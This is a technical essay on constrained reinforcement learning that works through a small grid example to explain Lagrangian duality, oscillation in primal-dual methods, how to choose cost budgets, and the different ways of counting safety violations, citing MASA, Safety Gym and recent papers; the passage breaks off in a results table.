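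Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the condition to prove strong duality in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They rewrite the problem in terms of occupancy measures, which makes the constraints linear, and then apply a standard theorem of convex optimisation. Altman had earlier shown that, under appropriate conditions, the linear programme for problems with countably infinite state spaces has no duality gap.

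On a small grid, strong duality doesn't depend on Slater's condition. A finite linear programme with an optimal solution always has it, and at a budget of 0 every multiplier of 2 or more gives the correct limit of 6. However, this leaves an algorithm with no upper end to the range of multipliers it should search. With some slack, the right multiplier can't be larger than the following ratio:

(safe optimum's return − strictly safe policy's return) / slack

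On the six-cell grid with a budget of 0.25, the detour gives a bound of (6.5 − 6) / 0.25 = 2, which is exact. If standing still were the only strictly safe policy a researcher knew, the bound would be (6.5 + 20) / 0.25 = 106, and an algorithm would have to search a range 53 times as wide. Lu and colleagues restrict their multiplier to a range that, like this bound, grows as the slack shrinks, and they treat the slack as a measure of how hard the problem is.

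### Why learners oscillate

A primal-dual algorithm improves the policy and the multiplier in turn. It first changes the policy to raise the penalised return. It then raises the multiplier if the policy's cost exceeds the budget and lowers it if the cost is below. On the six-cell grid, suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round, and the algorithm changes the multiplier by 0.4 times the difference between the cost and the budget of 0.25:

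| Round | λ | Policy | Cost | Return | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | hazard route | 1 | 8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | detour | 0 | 6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 2.15 | detour | 0 | 6 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.05 | detour | 0 | 6 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.95 | hazard route | 1 | 8 | +0.3 |

The cycle repeats forever. A smaller step would keep the multiplier closer to 2, but the policy would still jump between the two routes. Over a cycle, the cost averages 0.25 and the return averages 6.5, which is the safe optimum. But the last policy, which a practitioner would normally keep, either exceeds the budget or has a return below 6.5.

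Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, so it oscillates instead of jumping. Lu and colleagues show this on a problem with one state and two actions, where one action earns a reward of 1 and the other satisfies the constraint. The agent must choose the second action at least 70% of the time, so the optimum is a 30/70 split, much like the agent's first move on the six-cell grid with a budget of 0.3. Over 1,000 updates, the standard primal-dual method NPG-PD oscillates around this split, while their new method settles on it.

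Most theoretical guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to the average of the policies from training. This average takes the form of a mixture policy, where the agent stores every policy and picks one at random before it acts. In their augmented Lagrangian paper, Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the chosen policy may seriously violate the constraint.

Memory use is a weak objection on a grid. Constrained Cliff World has 21 states and four actions, so storing 1,000 policies takes only 84,000 numbers, although 1,000 copies of a large neural network would be a burden. The safety objection depends on how often the agent picks a policy. If it picks a new one before each episode, the mixture from the table above crosses the hazard in a quarter of episodes, exactly like the single randomised policy. If it picks once and keeps that policy, there is a one in four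 chance that it crosses the hazard in every episode.

With a transition model, a researcher can avoid the choice by averaging the occupancy measures of the stored policies and computing a single policy from the average. This policy has the same expected return and cost as the mixture. Averaging the action probabilities directly does not work in general, because the stored policies may visit a given state at very different rates.

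### Making the last policy converge

Without a transition model, the algorithm itself has to be more stable. One approach adds a small bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, so that each multiplier has only one best policy. On the six-cell grid, consider only the choice at the start. With a bonus of strength τ, the best probability of crossing the hazard is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 2)/τ))

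With τ = 0.1, the probability is 50% at λ = 2, about 25% at λ = 2.11 and about 12% at λ = 2.2. A fixed multiplier now singles out the 25% mixture, and a small change in the multiplier no longer makes the agent switch completely from one route to the other. But the agent also randomises a little where it shouldn't, so τ has to be small. Lu and colleagues combine this bonus with a slight pull of the multiplier towards zero.

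The augmented Lagrangian method from their other 2026 paper adds a squared penalty of strength β that depends on the policy's average cost. On the six-cell grid, this gives a single best crossing probability, B + (2 − λ)/β, provided this lies between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.25, a starting multiplier of 0 and β = 10, the value Lu and colleagues used in their tests on small environments, an agent that solves each round exactly has crossing probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.275 in the first four rounds. The excess over the budget halves every round and falls below 0.001 by the ninth. The penalty makes the method stable but each round harder to solve, because the penalised reward changes with the policy, which rules out some standard tools for solving MDPs.

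Both papers prove that the last policy comes within any chosen error ε of the optimum, but their bounds on the number of updates differ. For small environments, the bound grows roughly as 1/ε^6 for the augmented Lagrangian method and 1/ε^3.5 for the simplest fast version of the entropy method. Halving the error therefore multiplies the first bound by 64 and the second by about 11. These are worst-case bounds, so actual running times may be much shorter. The first proof, unlike the second, also requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state, which is not true of the six-cell grid.

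The tests on Constrained Cliff World, where the agent must keep its expected discounted number of falls to 0.17 or less, agree with the theory on the main point. In the augmented Lagrangian paper, NPG-PD oscillates, while the new method converges smoothly to the optimal return without violating the constraint. Two older methods that use regularisation also settle without noticeable oscillation. However, a method by Müller and colleagues never reaches the optimal policy in that test, even though it has a proven guarantee for its last policy. The bound on the number of updates it needs grows as 1/ε^10, so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 1,024. A guarantee this weak is of little use for predicting the result of a run of practical length.

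Lu and colleagues report that their entropy method converges fastest on the same environment. In both papers, the researchers tried many settings for each method in the main comparison. Among the runs whose final policy broke the constraint by at most 0.001, they kept each method's closest to the optimal return. This shows what each method can do when well tuned, but it requires knowing the optimal return, so nobody could choose settings this way in an environment too large to solve.

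### Limits of the exact solution

The linear programme has one unknown for each state-action pair, so with four actions, the 10×10 grid with two identical boxes has up to about 1.9 million unknowns. If the policy also depends on the step number, this total is multiplied by the episode length. The programme can be solved in time polynomial in its size, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues still regard poor scaling as the main weakness of safety guarantees based on linear programming.

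With a single constraint, a researcher can go somewhat further by solving ordinary MDPs with different multipliers until the best policy switches from exceeding the budget to staying within it. Mixing the policies on either side of the switch gives the safe optimum. On the six-cell grid, λ = 1.99 gives the hazard route and λ = 2.01 gives the detour, and the optimum mixes 25% of the first with 75% of the second.

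If a researcher estimates the transition probabilities from data, a small error can make the programme unsolvable, because every policy may appear to exceed the budget. When this happens in the algorithm of Provodin and colleagues, the agent acts uniformly at random and tries again later with more data. Random actions gather information but do not keep the agent out of hazards. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues instead search over all transition models compatible with the data, a set that very probably includes the true model, and solve for the most favourable combination of model and policy.

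They also calculate how many sampled moves are enough to guarantee a good result. For a problem with six states, four actions, 20 steps, one constraint and rewards rescaled between 0 and 1, their formula gives about 380 billion samples for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Raising the number of constraints from one to ten adds only about 11%. The formula must hold for the worst environment of that size. If a researcher knows that moves on the six-cell grid never slip, trying each of the 20 pairs of cell and action once reveals the whole model.

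## How a cost budget is set

On a small grid, an exact solver can also show which budgets are worth testing before a researcher trains any agent.

### The useful range

To find the useful range of budgets, the researcher solves two ordinary MDPs. The first ignores reward and minimizes expected cost. This minimum is the lower end of the range, since no policy can satisfy a smaller budget. The second ignores cost and maximizes return. If several policies tie for the highest return, the researcher takes the one with the lowest expected cost. That policy's cost is the upper end of the range, since the unconstrained optimum already satisfies any budget at or above it and the constraint changes nothing.

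The range is 0 to 1 on the six-cell grid and 0 to 5 on Sokoban, because Sokoban's short route leaves the box in the corner for five steps. On Island Navigation and Conveyor Belt, both ends are 0, so no budget forces the agent to give up return. Without the tie-break, the solver might pick a policy on Conveyor Belt that rescues the vase and then breaks it at step 9, which would wrongly put the upper end at 42.

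Random slips raise the lowest achievable cost. With one slip in ten, costs on the six-cell grid range from about 0.075 to about 1.04, if we ignore the step limit. With one slip in five, the lowest cost rises to about 0.17, so a budget of 0.1 that was achievable at the lower slip rate becomes impossible to meet.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) found the same thing on a larger grid in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, where they tested two fixed budgets while varying the probability that the agent moves as intended. When this probability was too low, no policy could satisfy the budget, so the linear programme had no solution. An experimenter who varies the noise should therefore recompute the range each time.

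When a task has two budgets, the designer has to check that a single policy can meet both. Suppose each step on the six-cell grid, without slips, also uses one unit of energy. The agent can meet an energy budget of 3 by crossing the hazard, or a hazard budget of 0 by taking the detour, but no policy meets both. To bring its average energy use down to 3, the agent must cross the hazard in at least half of its episodes, so the lowest hazard budget it can meet is 0.5.

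### Why one budget is not enough

Testing with a single budget can make a poor algorithm look good. For example, an agent that always takes the detour or always crosses the hazard may do well at one budget even though its behavior doesn't depend on the budget.

| Budget | Safe optimum's return | Return lost by always taking the detour | Excess cost of always crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
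| 0.25 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that ignores its budget can still look optimal if it is tested at only one. An agent that never crosses looks optimal only at a budget of 0, one that crosses half the time only at 0.5, and one that always crosses only at 1. Researchers therefore have to test several budgets to see whether an agent's behaviour changes with the constraint.

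A sweep also shows how much each extra unit of budget increases the return. On a map with several hazards, this gain usually shrinks in stages because the agent uses the most valuable shortcuts first.

Researchers can compare grids with different ranges by setting budgets at fixed fractions of each range, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The 50% budget is 0.5 on the six-cell grid, 2.5 on Sokoban and about 0.56 on the six-cell grid with one slip in ten. The 0% budget is an especially severe test because it leaves the agent no room for error.

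On a small grid, a researcher can run a sweep just by solving the linear programme again for each budget. Training can take much more computation, since many algorithms need a new agent for every budget. Brahmanage and Kumar avoid this by giving their agent the budget as an input. In their main tests, on simulated robots and driving tasks, they used budgets of 10, 20 and 40 or 20, 40 and 80, depending on the benchmark. They took these values from an existing benchmark to compare their results with earlier work.

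Averaging results over three cost budgets can hide a failure. If an agent's costs are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 times the respective budgets, the average is 0.83. Because this is below 1, the agent counts as safe, although it exceeds one budget by 50%. A table with a separate row for each budget would show the problem.

### The unit of the budget

A budget can limit the total cost of an episode, a discounted total or the average cost per step. The same number can be a much stricter limit on one of these than on another.

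With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as about 0.37 if it occurs 100 steps into the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each step in a hazard costs 1, and the discounted budget is 5. The agent can spend up to five steps in the hazard at the beginning of the episode, or up to twelve at the end. With an undiscounted budget of 5, it can spend up to five steps there, regardless of when they occur.

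The discount γ also determines how large the total can get. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. A budget of 5 is therefore 5% of the maximum when γ = 0.99 and 50% when γ = 0.9.

The average cost per step depends on how many steps the agent takes to reach the goal. Suppose again that the agent on the six-cell grid returns to the start whenever it reaches the goal. If the budget is 0.25 per trip, the agent can cross the hazard on a quarter of its trips. If the budget is 0.25 per step, it can cross on two thirds of them, because the safe steps on each trip bring the average down. An agent can also lower its average cost by taking extra safe steps, without having fewer accidents.

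Experimenters sometimes mix discounted and undiscounted costs. Satija and colleagues define their constraint on the undiscounted total, but they estimate future and past costs with a discount of 0.99 to match the methods they compare against. A pit 50 steps away then counts as about 6 instead of 10. The difference is small for an agent that walks straight to the goal, but an agent that wanders for most of the 200-step episode could underestimate its total cost considerably.

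### Average, per-episode and anytime budgets

In a standard CMDP, the budget applies to the average over episodes. A stricter version applies it to every episode separately. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a requirement that the running total never exceed the budget at any point in an episode:

P(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k) = 1

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so an episode that ends within the budget was within it at every step. The per-episode and anytime versions of the constraint are therefore the same.

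A budget on an episode's total cost differs from a budget that applies at every step if the agent can earn budget back. In an example from McMahan and Zhu, a car's fuel use is the cost, its tank size is the budget and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 10 units, and on a planned route the car would use 12 units, add 8 at a filling station and then use another 3. The final total is 7, which satisfies a per-episode budget, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station. An average budget would be even less suitable. If half of all trips needed 4 units without refuelling and half needed 14, the average of 9 would be within budget, but half of the cars would run out of fuel.

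With either of these strict budgets, the best return on the six-cell grid stays at 6 for every budget below 1 and jumps to 8 at 1, because a single crossing costs 1. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps are possible in general, which rules out standard linear programming for these problems. A sweep over strict budgets only needs values that match possible total costs, such as 0, 1 and 2, since the best return does not change between them.

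Lowering an average budget is a poor substitute for setting a strict one. With an average budget of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the best policy crosses less often, but each crossing still has a cost of 1. The policy stops crossing only when the average budget reaches 0. On a map with several hazards, an average budget of 0 would also rule out crossings that a strict budget of 1 or 2 allows.

An agent with a strict budget also needs to keep track of the cost it has already incurred. Suppose it makes two moves and can take a shortcut on each. A shortcut gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. With a budget of 1, an agent that ignores its past costs can safely take only one shortcut, for a return of 1. An agent that tracks them can take the first shortcut, and then the second if the first had a cost of 0, for an average return of 1.5.

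McMahan and Zhu add the running cost to the state and remove every action that could push that cost over the budget. An ordinary MDP solver can then find the best policy, which never needs to randomise. On a grid with 100 positions, whole-number costs and a budget of 20, there are at most 2,100 combinations of position and running cost. The method becomes impractical when costs have many decimal places, because the number of possible totals can grow very quickly. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

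Strict budgets also work badly with random slips. On the slippery six-cell grid, every policy has a tiny chance of entering the hazard on the first move and staying there for all 20 steps. Because a strict budget must hold with probability 1, no policy can satisfy one below 20, and every policy satisfies a budget of 20. An average budget still has a useful range on the same grid.

### What a budget of zero does

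If costs are never negative, the average cost can be 0 only if the cost is 0 in practically every episode. A budget of 0 therefore means that the agent must never enter a state that has a cost, whether the budget applies to the average, to each episode or to every moment.

When the budget is 0, any positive cost violates the constraint, however small. In MASA's graded example, a budget of 0 forbids being near an obstacle as well as colliding with one. Discounting doesn't change this, because a discounted cost is still greater than 0. The constraint becomes an avoidance requirement, but it doesn't require the agent to reach a goal.

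To meet this requirement, the agent also has to avoid situations from which an unsafe state is inevitable. On Conveyor Belt, an agent that pushes against a wall for its first three moves is too far away to save the vase. The vase is still intact and the cost is 0, but no policy can keep the total at 0.

Slater's condition also fails at a budget of 0, because no policy can cost less than that. This affects algorithms whose guarantees depend on the condition, such as that of Provodin and colleagues, which repeatedly samples a transition model based on the data so far and solves the constrained problem in that model. Their proof that these problems eventually become solvable assumes that some policy is strictly within the budget in the true environment. The sampled models give every possible transition at least a tiny probability. With a budget of 0, rounding aside, every policy in such a model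 would exceed the budget, and the algorithm would keep acting at random.

A small positive budget avoids this difficulty if the lowest achievable cost is 0. A budget of 0.01 on the six-cell grid allows one crossing per hundred episodes. If even that is unacceptable, the researcher needs a method designed for avoidance.

### Budgets in published experiments

| Grid | Budget | Unit | Cost of a violation | Reason given |
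|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsrover 4×4 | 0.2 | average per step | 1 in a risky cell | none |
| Marsrover 8×8 | 0.1 | average per step | 1 in a risky cell | none |
| Box | 0.6 | average per step | 1 per action while the box is in a corner | none |
| Pit grid | 20 | total per episode | 10 per pit cell | allows two pits |

Provodin and colleagues, who ran the first three experiments, give no reason for their budgets. The best policy on each grid mixes a fast route with a safe one, which shows that the budgets fall within the useful range. That is enough to test whether an algorithm finds the right mixture, but without knowing the ends of the range, a reader can't tell how demanding each budget is.

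A rough calculation suggests that the budget for Box is generous. If moves never slip and the routes match those in the repeating version of Sokoban considered earlier, the fast route takes six steps at a cost of 5, and the safe route takes eight steps at no cost. A budget of 0.6 per step would then let the agent push the box into the corner on about 77% of its trips. This budget is reasonable for testing optimisation, but few people would accept it as a safety standard.

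The Marsrover budget is half as large on the bigger map, possibly because longer trips include more safe steps, which lower the average cost per step. If so, the budget would have to shrink to stay equally strict.

The pit budget is easier to interpret because it is a multiple of the cost of one pit. Satija and colleagues say that it lets the agent cross at most two pits. But their constraint applies to the average over episodes, so an agent could cross no pits in half of its episodes and four in the other half. They also don't explain why two pits should be acceptable.

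Because the maps are random, the same budget is strict on some and irrelevant on others. If the goal is straight ahead, the shortest route has about a 38% chance of containing no more than two pits, ignoring the occasional random moves. On those maps, the unconstrained optimum already satisfies the budget, so a method that ignores costs would pass. Setting the budget separately for each map would make the test more consistent, but would mean giving up a simple rule about the number of pits.

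### Budgets that change during an episode

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, budget-conditioned reachability, limits an agent's actions according to how much of its budget is left. It first computes Q(s, a), the lowest expected discounted cost the agent can achieve from state s if it begins with action a. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected return among those for which Q(s, a) is at most its current budget, δ. Computing Q does not involve reward, so the method needs no Lagrange multiplier.

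If moves never slip, the budget changes after each step according to this rule:

new δ = (δ − c) / γ

After each step, the agent subtracts the cost c it just incurred from its remaining budget and divides the result by the discount, because future costs are now measured from one step later. For example, with a discount of 0.9 and a budget of 0.5, an agent at the start of the six-cell grid can't enter the hazard, which costs 1. If it stands still for seven steps, its budget grows to about 1.05 and it can cross. Discounting costs therefore lets an agent get around its budget by waiting, although waiting on this grid lowers the return too much to be worthwhile.

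Random moves make the simple rule unreliable. Suppose an action costs nothing itself but has a 10% chance of leading to a state where a future cost of 1 is unavoidable. If we ignore the discount, its expected cost is 0.1, so an agent with a budget of 0.1 can take it. An unlucky agent would then face a cost of 1 with a budget of only 0.1, and no action would be permissible. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update:

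new δ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ

Here V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the state the agent reaches. In the example, an unlucky agent gets a new budget of 1 and a lucky one gets 0, so the average is still 0.1. If the original budget is achievable, the agent always has at least one permissible action, and its expected cost stays within that budget.

The method can be too cautious because it forbids an action completely instead of allowing it some of the time. On the six-cell grid with a budget of 0.25, it never lets the agent enter the hazard at the start, since that would cost 1. The agent therefore always takes the detour and gets a return of 6, compared with 6.5 for the safe optimum. In their own grid experiment, Brahmanage and Kumar found only a small loss of return compared with the linear programme, and the gap closed as the moves became more reliable. That result would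 not carry over to a grid where the best policy has to mix two routes.

For tasks with a fixed maximum length, they recalculate the budget at each step from the undiscounted cost so far. If the total budget is B, the agent has spent C, and t of the H steps have passed, the rule is:

δ = (B − C) / (H − t) × (1 − γ^(H − t)) / (1 − γ)

The first factor spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps. The second sums the discount weights of those steps. Suppose the total budget is 5, the agent has used 2 by step 50 of 100, and the discount is 0.99. The remaining 3 units allow 0.06 per step, and the weights of the last 50 steps sum to about 39.5. The current budget is therefore 0.06 × 39.5, or about 2.37.

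This figure is lower than 3 because the rule assumes that the agent will spread its costs over all the remaining time, and discounting reduces later costs more. If the only way forward led straight through three hazardous cells, their discounted cost would be about 2.97. The rule would forbid that route, even though the agent has exactly enough of its original budget left to take it.

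## How violations are counted

The number of violations can depend on whether the researcher compares the budget with a policy's expected cost or with the cost of each episode. On the six-cell grid with a budget of 0.25, the safe optimum crosses the hazard in 25% of its episodes, and each crossing has a cost of 1. Its expected cost is exactly 0.25, so it satisfies the constraint, but every episode with a crossing exceeds 0.25. A researcher could truthfully report either no violation or a violation rate of 25%.

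### Four measures of the same behaviour

Researchers can summarise a policy's safety in at least four ways:

- The expected cumulative cost is the average total cost per episode.
- The share of episodes over budget counts the episodes whose own total exceeds the budget.
- The share of unsafe steps divides the number of unsafe steps by the number of all steps.
- The probability of any unsafe event is the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step.

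Suppose three agents play many episodes of 100 steps. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 1.

| Agent | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Unsafe steps | Episodes with any unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe step in every episode | 1 | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Two unsafe steps in every second episode | 1 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

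All three agents meet an expected-cost constraint exactly, but which one is safest depends on the kind of harm. If a single unsafe step can be fatal, the third agent is safest because 99% of its episodes have no unsafe steps. If harm builds up with exposure, as it does with radiation, the first agent is safer because it never gets a large dose.

When episodes differ in length, the share of unsafe steps also depends on how the researcher averages. The safe optimum on the six-cell grid averages 0.25 unsafe steps and 3.5 total steps per episode, so about 7% of its steps are unsafe. But half the steps in a crossing episode are unsafe and none in a detour are, so the average of the per-episode shares is 12.5%.

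Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compare seven ways to state a safety constraint. Some limit an average and others must hold with probability 1. Some apply to a whole episode and others to every step. The survey also gives a useful inequality:

P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

The probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, because an episode with several unsafe steps counts once towards the first and several times towards the second. Constraints on the probability are hard to solve directly, so a researcher who wants at most 1% of episodes to contain an unsafe step can instead set a budget of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. Any policy within that budget also meets the 1% limit.

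Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, as a substitute for limiting the probability of any unsafe event, can be far too strict when costs persist. On Conveyor Belt, an agent that breaks the vase at step 4 in 1% of its episodes meets a 1% limit on that probability, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.47, which is 47 times the substitute budget of 0.01. The probability is the better measure on that grid because it doesn't depend on how early the vase breaks.

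Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that an average cost doesn't distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, mild ones. They propose a measure for training based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. An agent that crosses a one-cell hazard ten times and an agent that stays in it for ten steps both have a cost of 10, but their longest runs are 1 and 10. The measure captures severity if staying in danger makes the harm worse. On Conveyor Belt, it would mostly reflect how early the vase broke.

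### What MASA's monitor checks

The MASA software also uses both an average budget and a per-episode budget. Its introduction to safe reinforcement learning defines a CMDP by its expected cost and calls violations soft, since occasional ones may be acceptable if the budget holds. In the source code, MASA's CMDP monitor applies a stricter rule, returning a "satisfied" value of 1 if the total cost of a single episode is within the budget and 0 otherwise.

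With a budget of 0.25, the safe optimum on the six-cell grid has an average "satisfied" value of 0.75. A researcher who keeps only agents with a value of 1 would reject it and choose the detour, whose return is 0.5 lower. To test the constraint as the documentation defines it, the researcher has to average the cumulative cost, which the monitor also outputs, over many episodes and compare that average with the budget.

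The code's default budget of 20 is too high for some grids. On Island Navigation, where the total cost can't exceed 1, an agent that walks into the water in every episode would still satisfy the constraint. On Conveyor Belt, an agent could break the vase at step 31 or later and still stay within the budget.

The monitor also outputs a "violation" flag at each step, which is 1 if that step's cost is at least 0.5, regardless of the budget. MASA's introduction uses energy consumption of 0.1 per step as an example of a cost. Over a 300-step episode, this adds up to 30, which exceeds the default budget of 20 without any step being flagged. In MASA's graded example, a collision has a cost of 10, so one collision sets the flag but uses only half of the default budget.

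MASA's guide to cost functions counts costs above 0.5 as violations, but the code also counts a cost of exactly 0.5. Designers can avoid this small inconsistency by not using that value.

### Five constraints on the same labels

MASA's *Constraints Tour* feeds identical labels to five monitors on Colour Grid World. Besides the familiar budget of 0 ("cmdp") and 10% limit on unsafe steps ("prob"), it includes three others:

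- "pctl" has a limit of 1% on the probability of an unsafe event.
- "reach_avoid" requires the agent to reach the goal and avoid blue.
- "ltl_safety" uses a small automaton that moves to an unsafe state when the agent enters blue.

The scripted walk into the blue cell fails all five. A second script, eight moves down and eight to the right, reaches the goal without touching blue and passes all five. These two runs check that the monitors work, but they don't make the verdicts differ. The last two rows of this table add runs that do, worked out from the same settings:

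| Run | cmdp | prob | pctl | reach_avoid | ltl_safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue after four moves | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Goal after 16 moves, no blue | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 40 steps, one visit to blue, no goal | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 40 steps, neither blue nor goal | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

"cmdp", "pctl" and "ltl_safety" agree in every row because, with a budget of 0 and costs of 0 or 1, all three test whether the agent ever entered blue. They would disagree under other settings, such as a budget of 1, where a single visit to blue would pass "cmdp" but fail the other two.

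The name "pctl" refers to probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%". MASA's *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) Constraint* explains that the current monitor doesn't calculate a probability. It records whether any unsafe step has occurred and stores the limit without using it, so changing the limit from 1% to 90% would not change any episode's verdict. To test a 1% limit, a researcher would have to run many episodes and compute the share that failed.

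The "prob" monitor has a similar drawback. MASA's *Step-wise Probabilistic Constraint* defines its measure as the fraction of unsafe steps within one episode, so it describes that run rather than the policy's long-run behaviour. MASA's monitors also count the starting state, so a two-move crossing of the six-cell grid has one unsafe state out of three.

Chance also affects the verdicts in the tour. Both scripts begin with four moves down from the same corner, but only one leads the agent into the blue cell, because the tutorial runs each with a different random seed, so the agent slips at different times.

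### During training and after it

A trained agent may be safe only because it had many accidents while learning. Ray and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2019 to record both periods. At the time, some researchers compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes in cost, while others counted every entry into an undesired state. The Safety Gym protocol uses three numbers:

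- the final policy's average return
- the final policy's average cost per episode, compared with the budget
- the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps

Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes on the six-cell grid with a budget of 0.25. It crosses the hazard in the first 400 episodes and takes the detour in the remaining 600. The final policy has a return of 6 and a cost of 0, so it satisfies the constraint. Training took 3,200 steps and had a total cost of 400, for a cost rate of 0.125 per step. Episodes averaged 3.2 steps, so the average cost per episode was 0.4. The agent was therefore over budget on average during training, which the final policy's cost does not show.

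Ray and colleagues knew that the cost rate was a debatable choice. They counted every cost, rather than only the excess over the budget, arguing that equal total costs usually mean equal risk. The drawback is that an agent scores worse for using a budget that the designer has allowed. On the six-cell grid, the safe optimum has a higher cost rate than the detour, even though both satisfy the constraint.

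The cost rate can't detect instability. An agent that alternates between crossing for 100 episodes and taking the detour for 300 has the same cost rate as one that crosses at random in a quarter of episodes. If training stops during one of the 100-episode blocks, the first agent's final policy crosses every time.

Logging can also hide early violations. According to MASA's *Metrics*, the library's loggers typically show an average over a rolling window of recent values. In the example with 400 early crossings, a window of 100 episodes would show an average cost of 1 at episode 400 and 0 from episode 500 on. A researcher who wants the total for training has to add up the costs separately.

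Many agents choose some actions at random while they learn, so their training episodes can include accidents that the final policy would avoid. Testing the final policy separately leaves these accidents out of its results. MASA's *Tabular Safe RL Baselines* logs training and evaluation episodes separately. If the agent had to learn in the real world, evaluation results alone would be misleading, because every accident during training would do actual harm.

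### Violations that cancel out

To measure safety over a whole training run, theorists often add up each episode's distance from the budget. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k, and let B be the budget. There are two common sums:

signed violation = Σ (Cₖ − B)

positive-part violation = Σ max(0, Cₖ − B)

Only the signed version lets episodes below the budget offset episodes above it. Suppose an agent alternates between policies with costs of 1 and 0 under a budget of 0.5. After 1,000 episodes, the signed violation is 0 because the 500 episodes that were 0.5 over budget cancel the 500 that were 0.5 under. The positive-part violation is 250 because it counts only the episodes over budget.

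The words "positive part" in a definition don't guarantee that nothing cancels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) first sums the excesses and then replaces a negative total with 0:

max(0, Σ (Cₖ − B))

For the alternating agent, this is also 0. A reader has to check whether the maximum is inside or outside the sum.

It also matters whether Cₖ is the policy's expected cost or the cost that the episode actually had. Compare the alternating agent with one that decides at random, with equal probability, whether to cross the hazard in each episode:

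| Agent, after 1,000 episodes with B = 0.5 | Signed violation, expected costs | Positive part, expected costs | Positive part, actual costs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses with probability 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Alternates between always and never crossing | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The second agent's policies exceed the budget half of the time, and only the middle measure shows this. The last column does not distinguish the two agents because it tests a per-episode budget, which even the safe optimum would fail. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, make the same distinction for a simpler learning problem in which each round consists of a single decision. They note that an algorithm that removes the allowed part from each cost before averaging solves a different and more pessimistic problem.

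Pandit and colleagues connect cancellation to the way many algorithms work. In a primal-dual method, the Lagrange multiplier controls only the signed sum, so an agent can exceed the budget early and compensate later. For example, with a budget of 0.25, the repeating cycle of one crossing and three detours on the six-cell grid returns the signed violation to 0 after every four rounds, but the positive-part violation grows by 0.75 per cycle and reaches 187.5 after 1,000 rounds.

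The same cancellation affects regret, the total amount by which an agent's return falls short of the safe optimum's. With a budget of 0.5, the safe optimum on the six-cell grid returns 7. An agent that alternates between the hazard route, which returns 8, and the detour, which returns 6, has a signed regret of 0 after 1,000 episodes. If episodes above 7 don't offset those below it, the regret is 500. Researchers call the versions without offsetting strong regret and strong violation.

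Theorists mostly care about how fast these sums grow. If a sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average violation per episode shrinks towards 0. For strong violation, this means the learner's policies exceed the budget by less and less on average, but for signed violation it may mean only that policies over the budget are offset by policies under it.

### Counting every step separately

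A stricter approach also removes cancellation within an episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits the mean cost of each action and measures violation by adding up the excess at every step where the agent's action is over the limit. The agent can't offset one dangerous action with low-cost actions before or after it.

The test environment is a 5×5 grid. The agent starts at the middle of the left edge, and the goal is at the middle of the right edge. Every episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. The average reward is 0.9 per step at the goal and 0.1 elsewhere, so each step of delay lowers the average total reward by 0.8.

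In the middle three rows, any action that might carry the agent across the line between the third and fourth columns has a mean cost between 0.7 and 0.85, above the limit of 0.6. Other actions away from the goal have mean costs between 0.15 and 0.3. Moves succeed 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the cell and action, and otherwise the agent slips sideways.

If moves never slipped, the direct route would take four steps and earn an average return of 14.8, while the shortest route along the top or bottom row would take eight steps and earn 11.6. The conflict between return and safety is therefore substantial, but a budget on the whole episode would not capture it, because allowing 0.6 per step for 20 steps gives a total of 12, and the direct route uses at most 1.75 of that.

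Each algorithm learned for 10,000 episodes on eight versions of the grid, with five random seeds per version. The new algorithm, SVAE, keeps a list of actions that might still be safe and plans using only those actions, exploring less where outcomes vary little. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues compared it mainly with SUCBVI, an existing method to which they added the same safety filter. They also ran MVP-V, which ignores the constraint, with and without the filter.

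| Method | Signed regret | Strong regret | Step-wise violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAE | −2,406 | 1,428 | 1,426 |
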